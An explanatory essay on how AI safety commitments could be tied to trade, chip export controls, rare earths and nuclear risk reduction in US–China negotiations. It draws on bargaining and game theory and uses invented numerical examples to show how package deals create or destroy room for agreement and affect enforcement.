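# Issue linkage between AI and trade, climate and nuclear negotiations

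## What issue linkage is, and what AI commitments could be tied to

Issue linkage means negotiating two or more issues together, so that settling one depends on settling another. Diplomats have long used it in trade, arms control and environmental talks, and AI is now being negotiated this way too. In September 2026 the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations that also covered tariff cuts and extending a trade truce, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to concern national security, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Within a week both governments had announced a channel for handling such incidents.

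Discussing AI and trade in the same meetings does not by itself link them. The same announcements covered tariff cuts on roughly $30 billion of goods, but Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree* (2026) does not describe either item as a condition of the other. The two governments may have had a private understanding, but outsiders cannot tell. Officials who bargain over tariffs now also handle AI, however, and they could make one depend on the other whenever they chose. Tying an AI commitment (a state's promise about AI, such as testing models, reporting incidents, limiting military use or restricting development) to another issue might win over a government that would otherwise refuse. It might also hold up progress on AI safety until an unrelated dispute is settled.

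### Basic terms

Each party to a negotiation compares any offer with its no-agreement outcome, which is what it gets if the talks fail. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to its no-agreement outcome. If no such deal exists, the talks fail however skilful the negotiators are.

An invented example shows how linkage can create a bargaining range where none existed. Suppose a pact on reporting AI incidents is worth 4 to the United States, compared with having no pact, and minus 1 to China, which fears exposing its laboratories. Suppose also that an American tariff cut is worth 3 to China and minus 2 to the United States. China would refuse the pact alone and the United States would refuse the tariff cut alone, but each country gains 2 if they agree to both. This combination is a package deal, a single agreement that covers several issues and that the parties accept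 or reject as a whole. The tariff cut is a side payment, something of value given to a party so that it accepts terms it would otherwise refuse. Side payments can also be money.

*Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) models linkage on the assumption that failed talks leave the status quo in place. That is a reasonable simplification for textile quotas, but it fits AI less well because developers keep building stronger systems during negotiations. A government that rejects an offer this year may face a worse no-agreement outcome next year, or a better one if it is catching up.

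*The Politics of Linkage* (Stein, 1980) defined linkage as a state making its conduct on one issue depend on another state's behaviour on a different issue. A government can do this without the other state's consent. For example, the United States can tie chip sales to China's conduct, and China can do the same to the United States with rare earths.

### Three uses of linkage

The numerical example above is a case of compensation, in which a reluctant party gets something it wants on another issue. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, made the classic case for this use. They observed that most of the well-publicised linkage proposals of their time came from countries trying to use their power in one area to gain in another. Drawing on the economic theory of exchange, they argued that linkage could also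 benefit both sides by letting governments complete more deals. The party that needs compensation may also be a domestic group. A working paper by the political scientist Boram Lee describes how the United States has long combined issues in trade talks to widen domestic support for trade liberalization.

Coercion uses the same link as a threat. Between 1969 and 1972, President Richard Nixon got Japan to limit its textile exports to the United States by linking them to the return of Okinawa, the Japanese prefecture that American forces still occupied. Musgrave treats the episode as a stronger state forcing a weaker one into a lopsided deal. Compensation improves the offer, while coercion worsens what the other side gets if it refuses, but the two sides often disagree about which is happening. If Washington offers to relax a chip restriction it imposed a few years earlier, American officials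 may see a concession, while Chinese officials may see the partial lifting of a penalty that should never have existed. How much each side thinks is owed in return depends on which description it accepts.

A third use of linkage is to discourage cheating after the parties sign, because a state that breaks its word on one issue may lose cooperation on others. In *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, McGinnis (1986) studied pairs of players who face several repeated prisoner's dilemmas at once. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. He proved that players who make their conduct in one game depend on what happens in the others can sustain cooperation in some games where it would not be rational if the game were played alone. *Linkage Politics*, by Susanne Lohmann, extends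 the idea to punishments that run across different sets of players, so that a breach in domestic politics can bring down an international bargain, and vice versa.

This third use is especially attractive for AI because retaliation in kind is often a poor answer to a broken safety promise. A government that stops testing its own models because its rival has stopped mainly harms itself. A tariff or a cancelled licence may be a more believable threat. Someone must still detect the breach, however, and linkage by itself does not help with that.

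### Tactical and substantive linkage

Issue linkage can be tactical or substantive, and the difference matters for deciding what to tie to AI. Tactical linkage joins issues that are unrelated in substance, to gain leverage or compensate a party. Substantive linkage joins issues because what governments do on one changes the effects of the other. The political scientist Ernst Haas used this distinction in *Why Collaborate?* (1980), where he credited earlier work by Kenneth Oye with discussing the two kinds. *The Role of Issues in Negotiation*, a recent review of negotiation research, still sorts linkage the same way.

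Advanced chips and AI safety are linked in substance because developers need very large numbers of these chips to train and run the strongest models. Negotiators therefore cannot tell what an agreement will do unless they consider its chip and safety terms together. If China promised to test its most capable models before release and the United States licensed more chips in return, the extra chips would give China more models to test, and stronger ones. If China instead promised to restrict development, its stock of chips would largely determine how quickly it could break the promise, and inspectors might count chips to check compliance.

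Goods unrelated to AI, such as soybeans, could also be exchanged for an AI commitment. Asia Times (2026) reported that a summit in Beijing in May 2026 produced Chinese commitments on American soybeans, energy and aircraft. Doubling the soybean order would not make any model safer or more dangerous, or make a testing pledge easier to verify. It could be exchanged for an AI commitment only because somebody wants to sell soybeans.

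Substantive linkage is usually better for designing the terms of an agreement, but linking unrelated issues can be better when a government offers something in exchange for safety promises. Offering chips increases the AI capability that the promises are meant to govern, while offering soybeans does not.

Whether a link is substantive or tactical depends partly on what the negotiators believe. Haas argued that states redefine and link issues as their knowledge and objectives change. Ruggie and colleagues (2005), reviewing his work, describe governments that regroup issues into temporary bundles, which over many rounds come closer to what experts agree about cause and effect. On this view, a substantive link needs some shared understanding of causes. For example, an American official may believe that chip supply drives AI risk, while a Chinese counterpart believes that chip restrictions exist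 to hold back China's economy. The American would then see the link as substantive, but the Chinese official would see it as tactical and treat a chip licence much like a tariff.

Scholars disagree even about old cases. Haas thought that the United Nations talks on the law of the sea had packaged their issues too early, since fishing, mining and the other issues had little in common beyond being on or under the water. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post that quotes the passage, calls this judgement plainly wrong. Musgrave objects that Haas, like Tollison and Willett, expected linked issues to have some intrinsic connection. The link between textiles and Okinawa held even though the two issues had no such connection.

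### What the parties could trade

AI commitments could be packaged with at least six other things. The table gives the main holder of each and its connection, if any, to AI safety.

| Item | Who could offer it | Connection to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI commitments | Any state with advanced developers or military AI, above all the United States and China | The commitments themselves |
| Chip licences | The United States and allies that make chips or chipmaking machines | Direct: chips set how much AI a country can train and run |
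| Tariff cuts | Both sides | None |
| Rare earths | Mainly China | Slight: electronics makers need them, but so do many other industries |
| Technology transfer (sharing equipment, know-how or access to models) | States with advanced AI, to states without it | Direct: it spreads both the benefits and the capability |
| Nuclear risk reduction | Nuclear powers | Direct where AI enters warning or launch systems, otherwise slight |
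| Energy or emissions pledges | Any state with large data centres | Partial: power supply limits computing, but a pledge on emissions does not change how a model behaves |

Several of these were already on the agenda in September 2026. The tariff cuts covered American farm goods, wood and cosmetics, and Chinese small appliances, toys and decorations, according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026). These goods are unrelated to AI. The leaders also discussed the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets. China had restricted their export in 2025 in response to American tariffs, as Fortune noted, so rare earths give Beijing leverage to offset Washington's control over chips. The two governments agreed to work towards a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. China also agreed to buy at least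 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, which is an energy deal rather than a climate pledge.

Of these items, chip licences are the most closely tied to AI and probably the ones China values most. Export controls are national rules that ban the sale of certain goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips, and to the machines that make such chips, since October 2022, with China as the main target. Its stated reasons were military, because the chips can help a rival design weapons, plan operations and run surveillance. Many supporters of the controls have the broader aim of preserving an American lead in AI as a whole.

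Chips are also easier to control than trained models or research ideas, because officials can count them and stop them at a border. Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it in minutes, and research ideas cross borders freely. The chip supply chain also depends on a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A few governments acting together can therefore restrict supply and offer to restore it.

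However, controls adopted for security reasons are awkward to bargain with. Granting exceptions in exchange for concessions reduces security if the danger is real, and it gives Beijing grounds to doubt that security was ever Washington's reason for the controls.

### Compartmentalization and the hostage problem

The alternative to linkage is compartmentalization, which governments often prefer and which means keeping talks on one issue going whatever happens on the others. Nixon had similar leverage over Taiwan and South Korea, whose textiles also threatened American producers, but Musgrave shows that Nixon refused every suggestion to use security ties against them. Musgrave concludes that a president's independence may matter more for resisting linkage than for forcing it. More recently, *Xi Comes to Washington*, from the American think tank the Heritage Foundation, urged the administration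 to keep arms sales to Taiwan out of any bargain with Beijing. eNCA reported that even within the September trade talks, American officials wanted to identify "non-sensitive" goods that the two sides could treat separately from later trade measures.

The main argument for compartmentalization, or keeping issues separate in negotiations, is the hostage problem, in which a dispute on one issue stops progress on another. A government can cause this deliberately by suspending talks that its rival values in order to win something elsewhere. It can also happen unplanned, because the same officials handle both issues and a collapsed meeting halts talks on everything on its agenda. In either case, the side that cares more about the suspended talks loses more, and a government that shows concern about AI safety may encourage its rival to use AI talks as leverage.

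The September arrangement faces this risk. China's commerce ministry placed the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, and the leaders extended the trade truce by only two months. The summit left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Suspending an alert channel does more harm than suspending most other arrangements, because governments need it most when relations are at their worst, which is also when one of them is most likely to walk out.

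But compartmentalization also rules out concessions on other issues that might have persuaded a reluctant government to accept an AI commitment. And one government cannot maintain it alone, because the other can always link the issues.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on when linkage would help AI agreements, but each has a gap when applied to AI. One kind is formal models, whose conclusions depend on their assumptions. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001), by Paola Conconi and Carlo Perroni, models countries linked by both trade and pollution, and finds that requiring agreements to cover both helps cooperation in some cases and not in others. Nobody has measured the values such a model would need for AI.

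Statistical studies compare many real negotiations. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) includes failed alliance talks, which most earlier work had left out, as well as successful ones, but it covers only European negotiations between 1860 and 1945. Historical cases such as Soviet–American arms control and the world trade rounds show what negotiators thought they were doing, but there are few such cases, and historians cannot observe how they would have gone without the link.

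The only evidence about AI itself is the diplomatic record, which is short. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), so no linked AI treaty exists whose results anyone could examine. Proposals from analysts and governments show which packages informed people consider possible, but the people making them often have a stake in the answer. A case for linking AI to a particular issue, or for keeping the two separate, has to draw on more than one of these sources, and it is weakest where it rests on a model or an analogy that recent diplomacy contradicts.

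## How a package deal creates or destroys room for agreement

A government that would lose from an agreement will refuse it unless it is compensated. Cash would be enough, but *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018), which surveys formal theories of linkage, notes that governments rarely pay each other for policy concessions. A concession on another issue can replace cash, which is the kind of exchange Tollison and Willett had in mind.

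Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that governments should negotiate everything together, because any restriction on the agenda rules out some useful exchanges. Conconi draws this implication from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient result whatever rights they start with. But most real negotiations cover one issue at a time, partly because bargaining takes time and resources, and partly because an extra issue can wreck a deal that would otherwise have gone through.

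### Adding and removing issues

Suppose country A wants country B to test its strongest AI models for dangerous capabilities, and B wants A to relax its export controls on AI chips. Compared with no agreement, testing would leave A better off by 5 and B worse off by 3, while relaxed controls would leave A worse off by 2 and B better off by 6. These numbers are invented. Neither deal would go through alone, because one side would lose, but together they leave each side better off by 3.

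*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) uses a range of international cases to examine what happens when negotiators add or remove issues. Adding an issue can create or widen a bargaining range, benefit one side at the other's expense, or shrink the range to nothing. Removing an issue can have any of these effects too. The table shows these effects for A and B.

| What is in the package | A | B | Total | Result |
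|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | +5 | −3 | +2 | B refuses |
| Relaxed chip controls | −2 | +6 | +4 | A refuses |
| Testing and chips | +3 | +3 | +6 | Both accept |
| Testing, chips and a third demand worth −2 to A and +2 to B | +1 | +5 | +6 | Both accept, but B gains far more |
| Testing, chips and a third demand worth −5 to A and +2 to B | −2 | +5 | +3 | A refuses unless B compensates it |

The third demand might be that A stop screening B's investments in its technology companies. If A loses only 2 by accepting this demand, it will sign reluctantly, because a net gain of 1 is still better than no agreement. If it loses 5, the whole package leaves A worse off by 2 and it will refuse, although the two countries together would still gain 3.

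B could still get A to accept the larger package by giving it something else worth more than 2, but B would then keep less than the 3 it already had from testing and chips. If B knew A's values, it would drop the demand, because A would lose more from it than B would gain, leaving less to divide. Talks can still fail over demands like this when B misjudges how much A minds, or when someone in B with a veto insists on them.

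Testing and chip access each raise the total when taken separately, by 2 and 4 respectively. If the two governments could pay each other in cash, they would not need to link these issues, because A could pay B between 3 and 5 to carry out the tests. So linkage is most useful where each issue is worth settling but only one side gains and the governments cannot pay each other.

The order of talks also matters. If A relaxes its controls first, B gains 6 and will then refuse to start testing, which would leave it 3 worse off. If B starts testing first, A has no reason to relax its controls afterwards. Conconi describes a stronger version of this problem from work by the economist Brian Copeland on trade and pollution. A country that exports pollution-intensive goods would like a binding free-trade agreement before any talks on pollution, because free trade commits it to heavier industry and so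 strengthens its position if the pollution talks fail. Importers of those goods prefer to negotiate both at once. Something similar could happen with chips. Once B had used imported chips to build a large AI industry, the industry might resist testing more strongly than before, and B's loss from testing might rise above 3.

A and B split the gains evenly only because of the numbers in the example. In general, the side that does better without an agreement can hold out for more. Leroux and Marrouch (2011), in *Bargaining with Linked Disagreement Points*, calculate how large this effect could be when two parties divide two issues, each worth 1 in total. Suppose one party's no-agreement payoffs on the two issues add up to 0.6 and the other's to 0.2. The standard solution, due to the mathematician John Nash, divides the gain over no agreement equally, which gives the stronger party 1.2 of the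 2 available. Leroux and Marrouch's own rule divides the full 2 in proportion to the no-agreement payoffs, which gives that party 1.5. They derive their rule from properties they consider desirable in a settlement, so it is closer to a recommendation than to a forecast of what negotiators do. Under both rules, a government gains by improving its no-agreement outcome before the talks begin, as B could by building its own chip industry.

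### When the issues interact

So far, the value of a package to each side has been the sum of the values it places on the separate issues. Leroux and Marrouch note that models in their branch of bargaining theory usually assume this. The assumption fits chips and testing poorly, because the chips help B build the models that the tests are supposed to make safe.

Suppose there is a probability p that the extra chips speed up B's progress so much that A loses 8 on them instead of 2. A then expects to gain 5 from testing and lose 2 + 6p on chips, for a net gain of 3 − 6p, which is positive only if p is below one half. The same package is worth 3 to A if p = 0 and −3 if p = 1. Two officials in A who agree about every term of the deal could therefore disagree about whether to sign it because they estimate p differently.

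A cautious government would want p to be well below one half, because the calculation treats a small chance of a large loss as no worse than a certain loss equal to its average. Sebenius describes how a buyer who finds a company too risky can bring in partners, each carrying a fraction of the risk, until together they can meet the seller's price. Bringing in allies would not help A much, because business partners divide a company's losses, whereas a dangerous AI model in B may threaten each ally as much as it threatens A.

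B has two better ways to save the deal. If A puts p at three quarters, A expects to lose 1.5. B gains 3, so it can add a concession worth slightly more than 1.5 to A and still come out ahead. The concession would have to be something whose value does not depend on how AI develops, such as a tariff cut. Alternatively, the two could agree on fewer chips. If A supplies only two thirds as many, and every gain and loss from chips shrinks in proportion, A accepts whenever p is below eleven twelfths. B would still sign, since its gain falls from 3 to 1 but remains positive. Governments have more room to bargain when they negotiate over how many chips to supply, rather than only whether to supply them.

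The interaction can also work in A's favour. Testing is worth more when the models are more powerful, so the extra chips could raise its value above 5. Whether this offsets the larger danger depends on how good the tests are. The two parts of the package support each other if the tests catch most dangerous models and B acts on the results. But if B's developers can pass the tests without making their models safer, A gets very little reassurance in return for its concession.

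### Who decides what goes into the package

So far, A and B have each acted like one person with fixed preferences. Musgrave adds domestic politics in a model with a president, a legislature and a foreign government. Only the president can make proposals, and either of the other two can veto them, which leaves existing policy in place. Every player has a preferred position on each issue, and the legislature and the foreign government each veto any proposal that is further from their own position than existing policy is.

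Musgrave's main example shows how a president can use this power to force a link. On each of two issues, the foreign government's preferred position is 0, the president's is 0.5 and the legislature's is 1. Existing policy on the first issue is 0.75. The president would like to lower it to 0.5, but the legislature vetoes the change because it moves policy further from 1. Existing policy on the second issue is 0.25. The president would like to raise it to 0.5, but the foreign government vetoes the change because it moves policy further from 0. The president then proposes moving both to 0.5 in a single package. On a graph with one issue on each axis, existing policy is about 0.79 from both the legislature's and the foreign government's preferred points, while the package is about 0.71 from both. Both accept because the package is closer to what they want, and the president gets his preferred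 policy on both issues.

The result depends on measuring distance in a straight line across the map, which makes one large disappointment worse for a player than two moderate ones. If the players instead added up their distances on the two issues, existing policy and the package would each be at a total distance of 1, and neither the legislature nor the foreign government would gain by agreeing. Musgrave argues, correctly, that the exact form of the payoffs does not affect the general point as long as some acceptable package remains, but whether one remains can depend on that form, as it does here.

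The same control of the agenda lets a president block a link. A legislature cannot easily negotiate abroad, so a package that both it and the foreign government would welcome may never be negotiated if the president dislikes it. A leader who wants to keep chip controls out of AI talks can probably do so, even if many legislators would accept a deal that included them. When a leader does link issues, as Nixon did with textiles and Okinawa, the terms will tend to suit the leader. In Musgrave's model nobody ends up worse off than before, but the legislature might have obtained a better deal by negotiating directly.

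A president also needs a second issue on which he could plausibly withhold cooperation. Musgrave's example is Canada in the 1970s, whose car exports worried Washington much as Japanese textiles did. The United States was responsible for most of Canada's defence, but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recognised that it could not stop defending Canada without exposing itself. It got no export limits. Some forms of cooperation on AI safety present the same problem. A government's threat to withhold a warning about a dangerous model is not very believable if the government would itself suffer from doing so.

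Every added issue also brings in people who can say no. A deal on model testing might need approval only from technology and security officials, while one that includes tariffs involves farmers, manufacturers and the legislators who represent them. Their opposition can give a negotiator leverage, because he can tell the other side that he cannot concede more. Between 1907 and 1911, Britain and its ally Japan quarrelled over a planned Japanese tariff. The British ambassador warned Japan's prime minister that public anger over the tariff would affect the alliance's renewal, and Japan modified its plan. The political scientist Christina Davis interprets this as Britain risking the alliance for some tariff concessions. Musgrave thinks the link may have saved the alliance by getting Japan to offer terms that Parliament could accept.

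### Hidden values and invented grievances

Musgrave assumes that the players know what the others want. He defends this assumption for alliances, arguing that American politics is open and that American intelligence agencies know a good deal about what allied governments think. The assumption fits the United States and China much less well. Neither government can be sure how much the other fears dangerous AI or how much it would give up for more chips, and each has reasons to mislead the other.

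*Informational Loss in Bundled Bargaining* (Chen and Eraslan, 2012) models how hidden preferences affect package deals. The chair of a legislature wants to change a policy and also has money to distribute. Two other legislators know privately where they stand on the policy. Before the chair makes a proposal, they tell her something about their positions, truthfully or not. If everyone's position were public, the chair would always do better by combining the policy and the money in one bill. When positions are hidden, combining them means that a disagreement about the policy can also block the distribution of money. It also lets the chair pay for support on the policy, so a legislator who nearly agrees with her is tempted to exaggerate his disagreement to get a better offer. The chair therefore learns less, and can end up worse off than if she had negotiated the two issues separately.

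B has the same temptation in the chip example. Suppose it claims that it would lose 5 from testing, not 3, because inspectors might learn its companies' secrets. If A believes this, it thinks B gains only 1 from the package and may add something to secure B's signature. B could go further and invent a grievance, such as an objection to A's AI research with a third country, so that A will offer it something to drop the complaint. If A does not believe B, or thinks B is asking too much, the talks stall over a complaint B never cared about, and both lose the 3 they would have gained.

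A government can also create leverage by adopting a real restriction mainly to trade it away. Conconi describes a model by the economist Nuno Limão in which a large country offers a small one lower tariffs in exchange for cooperation on issues such as labour or environmental standards. The offer is worth more when outsiders pay high tariffs, so the large country has a reason to raise tariffs on everyone else. Similarly, an exemption from chip controls is worth more to a country if its competitors remain under them. A government that expects to trade exemptions for safety promises therefore has some reason to keep its controls broader than security requires. Other governments can recognise this too, and may refuse to make concessions for the removal of a rule they think exists only to be traded away.

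Linkage can encourage honesty as well as deception. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) shows that talks on two issues can reveal what a government cares about when talks on one issue could not. In Trager's model, one state makes demands of another and may go to war if they are not met. With a single issue, the state would claim to be resolute whether it was or not, so its claim carries no information. With two issues, it can admit that one is not worth fighting over. It gives up a possible concession on that issue by doing so, which makes its claim about the other believable. Trager notes that the same structure fits ordinary talks in which the last resort is to reject an agreement rather than go to war.

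In the model's numerical example, there is a 60 per cent chance that the state making demands would fight over any given issue. If that state says that only the first issue matters, the other side becomes certain that this is true. If it says that both matter, the other side raises its estimate that this is true from 36 to 69 per cent. The remaining 31 per cent is the chance of a bluff, since states that care about neither issue also say that they care about both. So even in a model favourable to linkage, some governments invent grievances by insisting that everything on the agenda is vital, and a government that openly gives something up is easier to believe.

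Chen and Eraslan's result also depends on which information is private. In related work, they found that combining issues always helps when legislators' positions are public and only the weight each puts on policy relative to money is private. For AI, this suggests that a package is safer when A knows that B opposes testing but not how strongly. It is riskier when A cannot tell whether B objects at all, because B may be inventing the objection. The parallel is loose, since the chair in their model needs only one of the two other legislators' votes, while an agreement between two countries needs the consent of both.

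*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) proves a more optimistic result for people who face many independent copies of the same decision. A rule can bar each person from calling an issue vital more often than such issues normally are. As the number of copies grows, the losses from hidden preferences under this rule become negligible. Diplomats can borrow the idea by asking each side to rank its demands. But negotiators on AI have only a handful of dissimilar issues and no agreed record of how often each is vital, so the theorem offers them little protection against exaggerated demands.

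Trager cites the political scientist James Morrow's argument that an offer to link issues may look like weakness as well as willingness to compromise. A government that offers chips in exchange for testing reveals that it is worried about the other side's models, and the other side may respond by asking for more.

### The cost of a longer agenda

Longer agendas also take more work. Seven yes-or-no issues allow 128 packages, and negotiators must know roughly what each package is worth to both sides. Sebenius warned that complexity, transaction costs and unforeseen connections between issues can throw off simple calculations about adding or removing issues. Conconi reports that these costs rise with the number of countries as well as the number of issues, which helps explain why governments link issues more often in regional trade agreements than in worldwide ones.

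Delay is especially harmful in negotiations over AI. Suppose A and B take an extra year to settle the chip terms, and meanwhile B releases half of the models that A most wanted tested. The value of testing to A falls from 5 to 2.5, and A's gain from the package falls from 3 to 0.5. A modest extra demand from B would then end the talks. A narrow agreement on testing would have avoided the delay, but B would have refused it.

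### Putting numbers on the payoffs

All of these conclusions depend on payoffs that someone has to estimate, and negotiators sometimes try to do so. Sebenius mentions that in the talks on the Panama Canal and on American bases in the Philippines, analysts used formal methods to weigh several objectives at once. Such methods can help a delegation compare packages consistently, but they depend on the delegation's own judgements, including its guesses about the other side.

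Modellers have begun to specify payoffs for AI agreements too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models governments deciding whether to propose, join and comply with an agreement on AI restraint while the supply of computing power keeps growing. That improves on models in which nothing changes during the talks. But the paper assumes what the agreement is worth to each country and calls its calibration illustrative. It does not work out what happens when governments renegotiate, or when AI companies and governments respond to each other. Sebenius gave a similar warning about his own analysis, which treats each country as a single rational actor.

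Models of this kind can still show that adding issues does not always help, and that a package can fail even when it would benefit the two sides taken together. They can also show which number a decision depends on. In the chip example, it is the probability that extra chips would make B's models dangerous faster than testing could make them safe. Bargaining theory cannot estimate that probability, which depends on what B's developers would do with the chips and how well the tests work.

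## Whether tying agreements together makes them easier to enforce

A package that two governments willingly sign can still fail later if one of them keeps what it received and breaks its own promise. No court can make a great power test its AI models or hold down its tariffs, so an agreement between such states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Economists call the use of linkage to deter cheating "enforcement linkage". Conconi takes the term from a 2016 review by the economist Giovanni Maggi, who distinguished it from negotiating issues together and from using one issue to push countries into joining an agreement on another.

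### The condition for a promise to hold

Suppose two governments in the same position exchange promises that they must keep in every period. Cooperation is worth v more to each of them per period than no agreement. A government that cheats while the other keeps its word gains an extra t. The other government then finds out and never cooperates again, which game theorists call a grim trigger.

The cheater gains t now and loses v in every later period. Governments care less about later benefits than about present ones, so let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight they put on the next period. The lost benefits are then worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to [δ/(1−δ)]·v. The promise holds if

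t ≤ [δ/(1−δ)]·v

If δ is 0.8, the multiplier δ/(1−δ) is 4, so a government keeps a promise as long as its gain from cheating is no more than four times the value it gets from one period of cooperation. In the invented figures below, an AI agreement fails this test and a trade agreement passes it easily.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Value lost by cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone (t = 10, v = 2) | 10 | 8 | Fails |
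| Trade alone (t = 4, v = 3) | 4 | 12 | Holds |
| AI and trade linked | 14 | 20 | Holds |
| Trade alone, with t = 11 | 11 | 12 | Holds |
| AI and trade linked, with trade t = 11 | 21 | 20 | Fails |

Under the link, a breach of either agreement ends both, so a government that means to cheat on one may as well cheat on both. The agreements therefore hold if the combined future loss from ending them is at least as large as the combined gain from cheating. The trade agreement has 8 to spare, which more than covers the AI agreement's shortfall of 2, so the linked pair holds. Linking also lets less patient governments cooperate on AI, because the linked pair requires a discount factor (δ) of only 0.74, while the AI agreement alone requires at least 0.83.

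Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out this mechanism for companies that compete in several markets and want to keep prices high. They also showed that linking makes no difference when the issues are identical and separate and the players are alike, because the gain from cheating and the punishment rise in the same proportion. A cheater on two AI agreements like the one in the table would gain 20 and lose 16, so both agreements would still fail. Linking helps only if the punishment under one of the agreements is larger than the gain from breaking it.

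There is some evidence that companies cooperate more when they compete in many of the same markets. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* finds that American airlines that share few routes do not coordinate their fares, while those that share many coordinate almost perfectly. This may not carry over to AI agreements, because airlines can see each other's fares almost at once, whereas governments cannot see inside each other's AI laboratories.

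### How a link can bring down a sound agreement

The last two rows of the table show how linkage can make a sound trade agreement fail. A trade agreement with a larger temptation to cheat would still hold by itself, but when it is linked to the AI agreement, both fail. Governments that knew these numbers would keep the two separate, which is why linkage never does any harm in Bernheim and Whinston's theory. Linkage does harm when governments misjudge the temptation, or when they have told their voters that if one agreement ends, the other will too.

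McGinnis found that cooperation of this kind is often "very brittle", because adding or dropping an issue, or slightly changing the payoffs, can destroy it. Suppose the trade agreement's value in the example falls from 3 to 1.4 per period. A cheater then loses only 13.6 by breaking both agreements, less than the 14 it gains, so both collapse. The trade agreement would have survived on its own, because a cheater would lose 5.6 by breaking it and gain only 4.

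How much the threat of ending a linked agreement deters violations depends on what governments expect to gain from that agreement in future, however valuable it is today. If the United States and China expected their trade truce to lapse after its two-month extension, the threat of ending it early would deter very little.

### When one issue changes the value of another

The link described so far only moves enforcement power from trade to AI. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão, 2002) shows that this has a drawback when governments can choose how deeply to cooperate. If trade and pollution policies are independent, linking them makes pollution rules stricter but raises tariffs, or the reverse. Exporters who lose from the higher tariffs then have reason to oppose the link, even if their country gains overall.

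Linking can also create new enforcement power. In Limão's model, this happens when a higher tariff makes a pollution tax more worthwhile to the government that imposes it. A government cheats by raising tariffs and cutting pollution taxes. Once it has raised tariffs, it gains less from cutting the tax, so it gains less from cheating on both at once than the sum of what it would gain from cheating on each alone. The result holds only if pollution crosses borders, governments care a good deal about it, and industries that compete with imports have weak lobbies.

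Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, reaches a related result by considering how governments value outcomes. Two issues are substitutes if a gain on one matters less to a government that is already doing well on the other. Losing both agreements then hurts more than the two separate losses added together, and cheating on both brings less than the two separate gains added together. Suppose a government loses 6 per period instead of 5 when the AI and trade agreements both end, and gains 13 instead of 14 by cheating on both. Under the linked deal, the future losses from cheating then exceed the gain by 11, up from 6.

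Issues are complements in Spagnolo's sense if a gain on one makes a gain on the other more valuable, which makes cheating on both at once especially tempting. A government could do this whether or not the issues are linked, so linking does not cause the problem. Delegating the issues to independent agencies that cannot coordinate to break both agreements may work better than linking them. Linking can weaken cooperation if it makes such delegation impossible and neither agreement has much spare enforcement power to support the other.

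Chips and limits on AI development look like complements of this kind. A government that secretly exceeds a limit on training gains more if it has also diverted chips from their permitted use, and the diverted chips are worth more if it ignores the limit. The close connection that makes chips a natural subject for an AI agreement therefore also makes it more attractive to break both commitments at once. Farm tariffs are a better threat because they do not have this drawback.

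Countries do punish a breach on one issue by retaliating on another. Limão notes that Ecuador won authorization at the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend its intellectual property obligations to the European Union in retaliation for European policy on bananas. WTO rules permit this only as a fallback, and a wronged member should first retaliate in the sector where the breach occurred. In Spagnolo's model such limits can only do harm, but the model does not include false accusations.

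### Bringing in other players

Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* also allows third parties to punish a cheat on the victim's behalf. Linking domestic and international promises can help a government that has strong reasons to keep its promises at home but weak reasons to keep them abroad, because what Lohmann calls a credibility surplus at one level can cover the deficit at the other. For example, a leader might promise the legislature that any cut in AI testing will also end a popular trade deal. Lohmann also identifies conditions in which governments do better by keeping the two levels separate.

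After a breach, both sides would gain by forgetting it and cooperating again, so a cheater who expects this has little to fear from any such threat. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, studied whether this problem weakens enforcement when many partners can punish a cheater. They found no loss of enforcement when everyone can observe the cheating, or when only some players see it but one central player deals with many others who can talk to each other. American allies that supply chipmaking equipment could fill the role of those others against a state that broke an AI commitment, provided they shared what they knew and agreed that a breach had occurred.

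### False alarms

Now suppose that inspectors always catch real cheating but also accuse an innocent government in 10 per cent of periods, and that any accusation ends the agreement for good. Even if neither government cheats, the agreement has only about a one in three chance of lasting ten periods. Each government therefore has less to lose by cheating. The weight on the next period falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the multiplier falls from 4 to 0.72/0.28, or about 2.57.

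The linked deal then fails, because a party that cheats gains 14 and loses only 12.9. The trade agreement alone would have held at the same rate of false alarms, because a party that cheated would have gained 4 and lost 7.7.

*Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) studies this problem for companies that cannot tell whether a bad month came from weak demand or from a rival's secret price cut. In one example, each of two markets has a one in four chance of a bad month. If the companies treat the markets separately, cooperation breaks down in both with probability 1/16 and in exactly one with probability 6/16. If a bad month in either market ends cooperation in both, the chance that both break down rises to 7/16, and cooperation never breaks down in only one.

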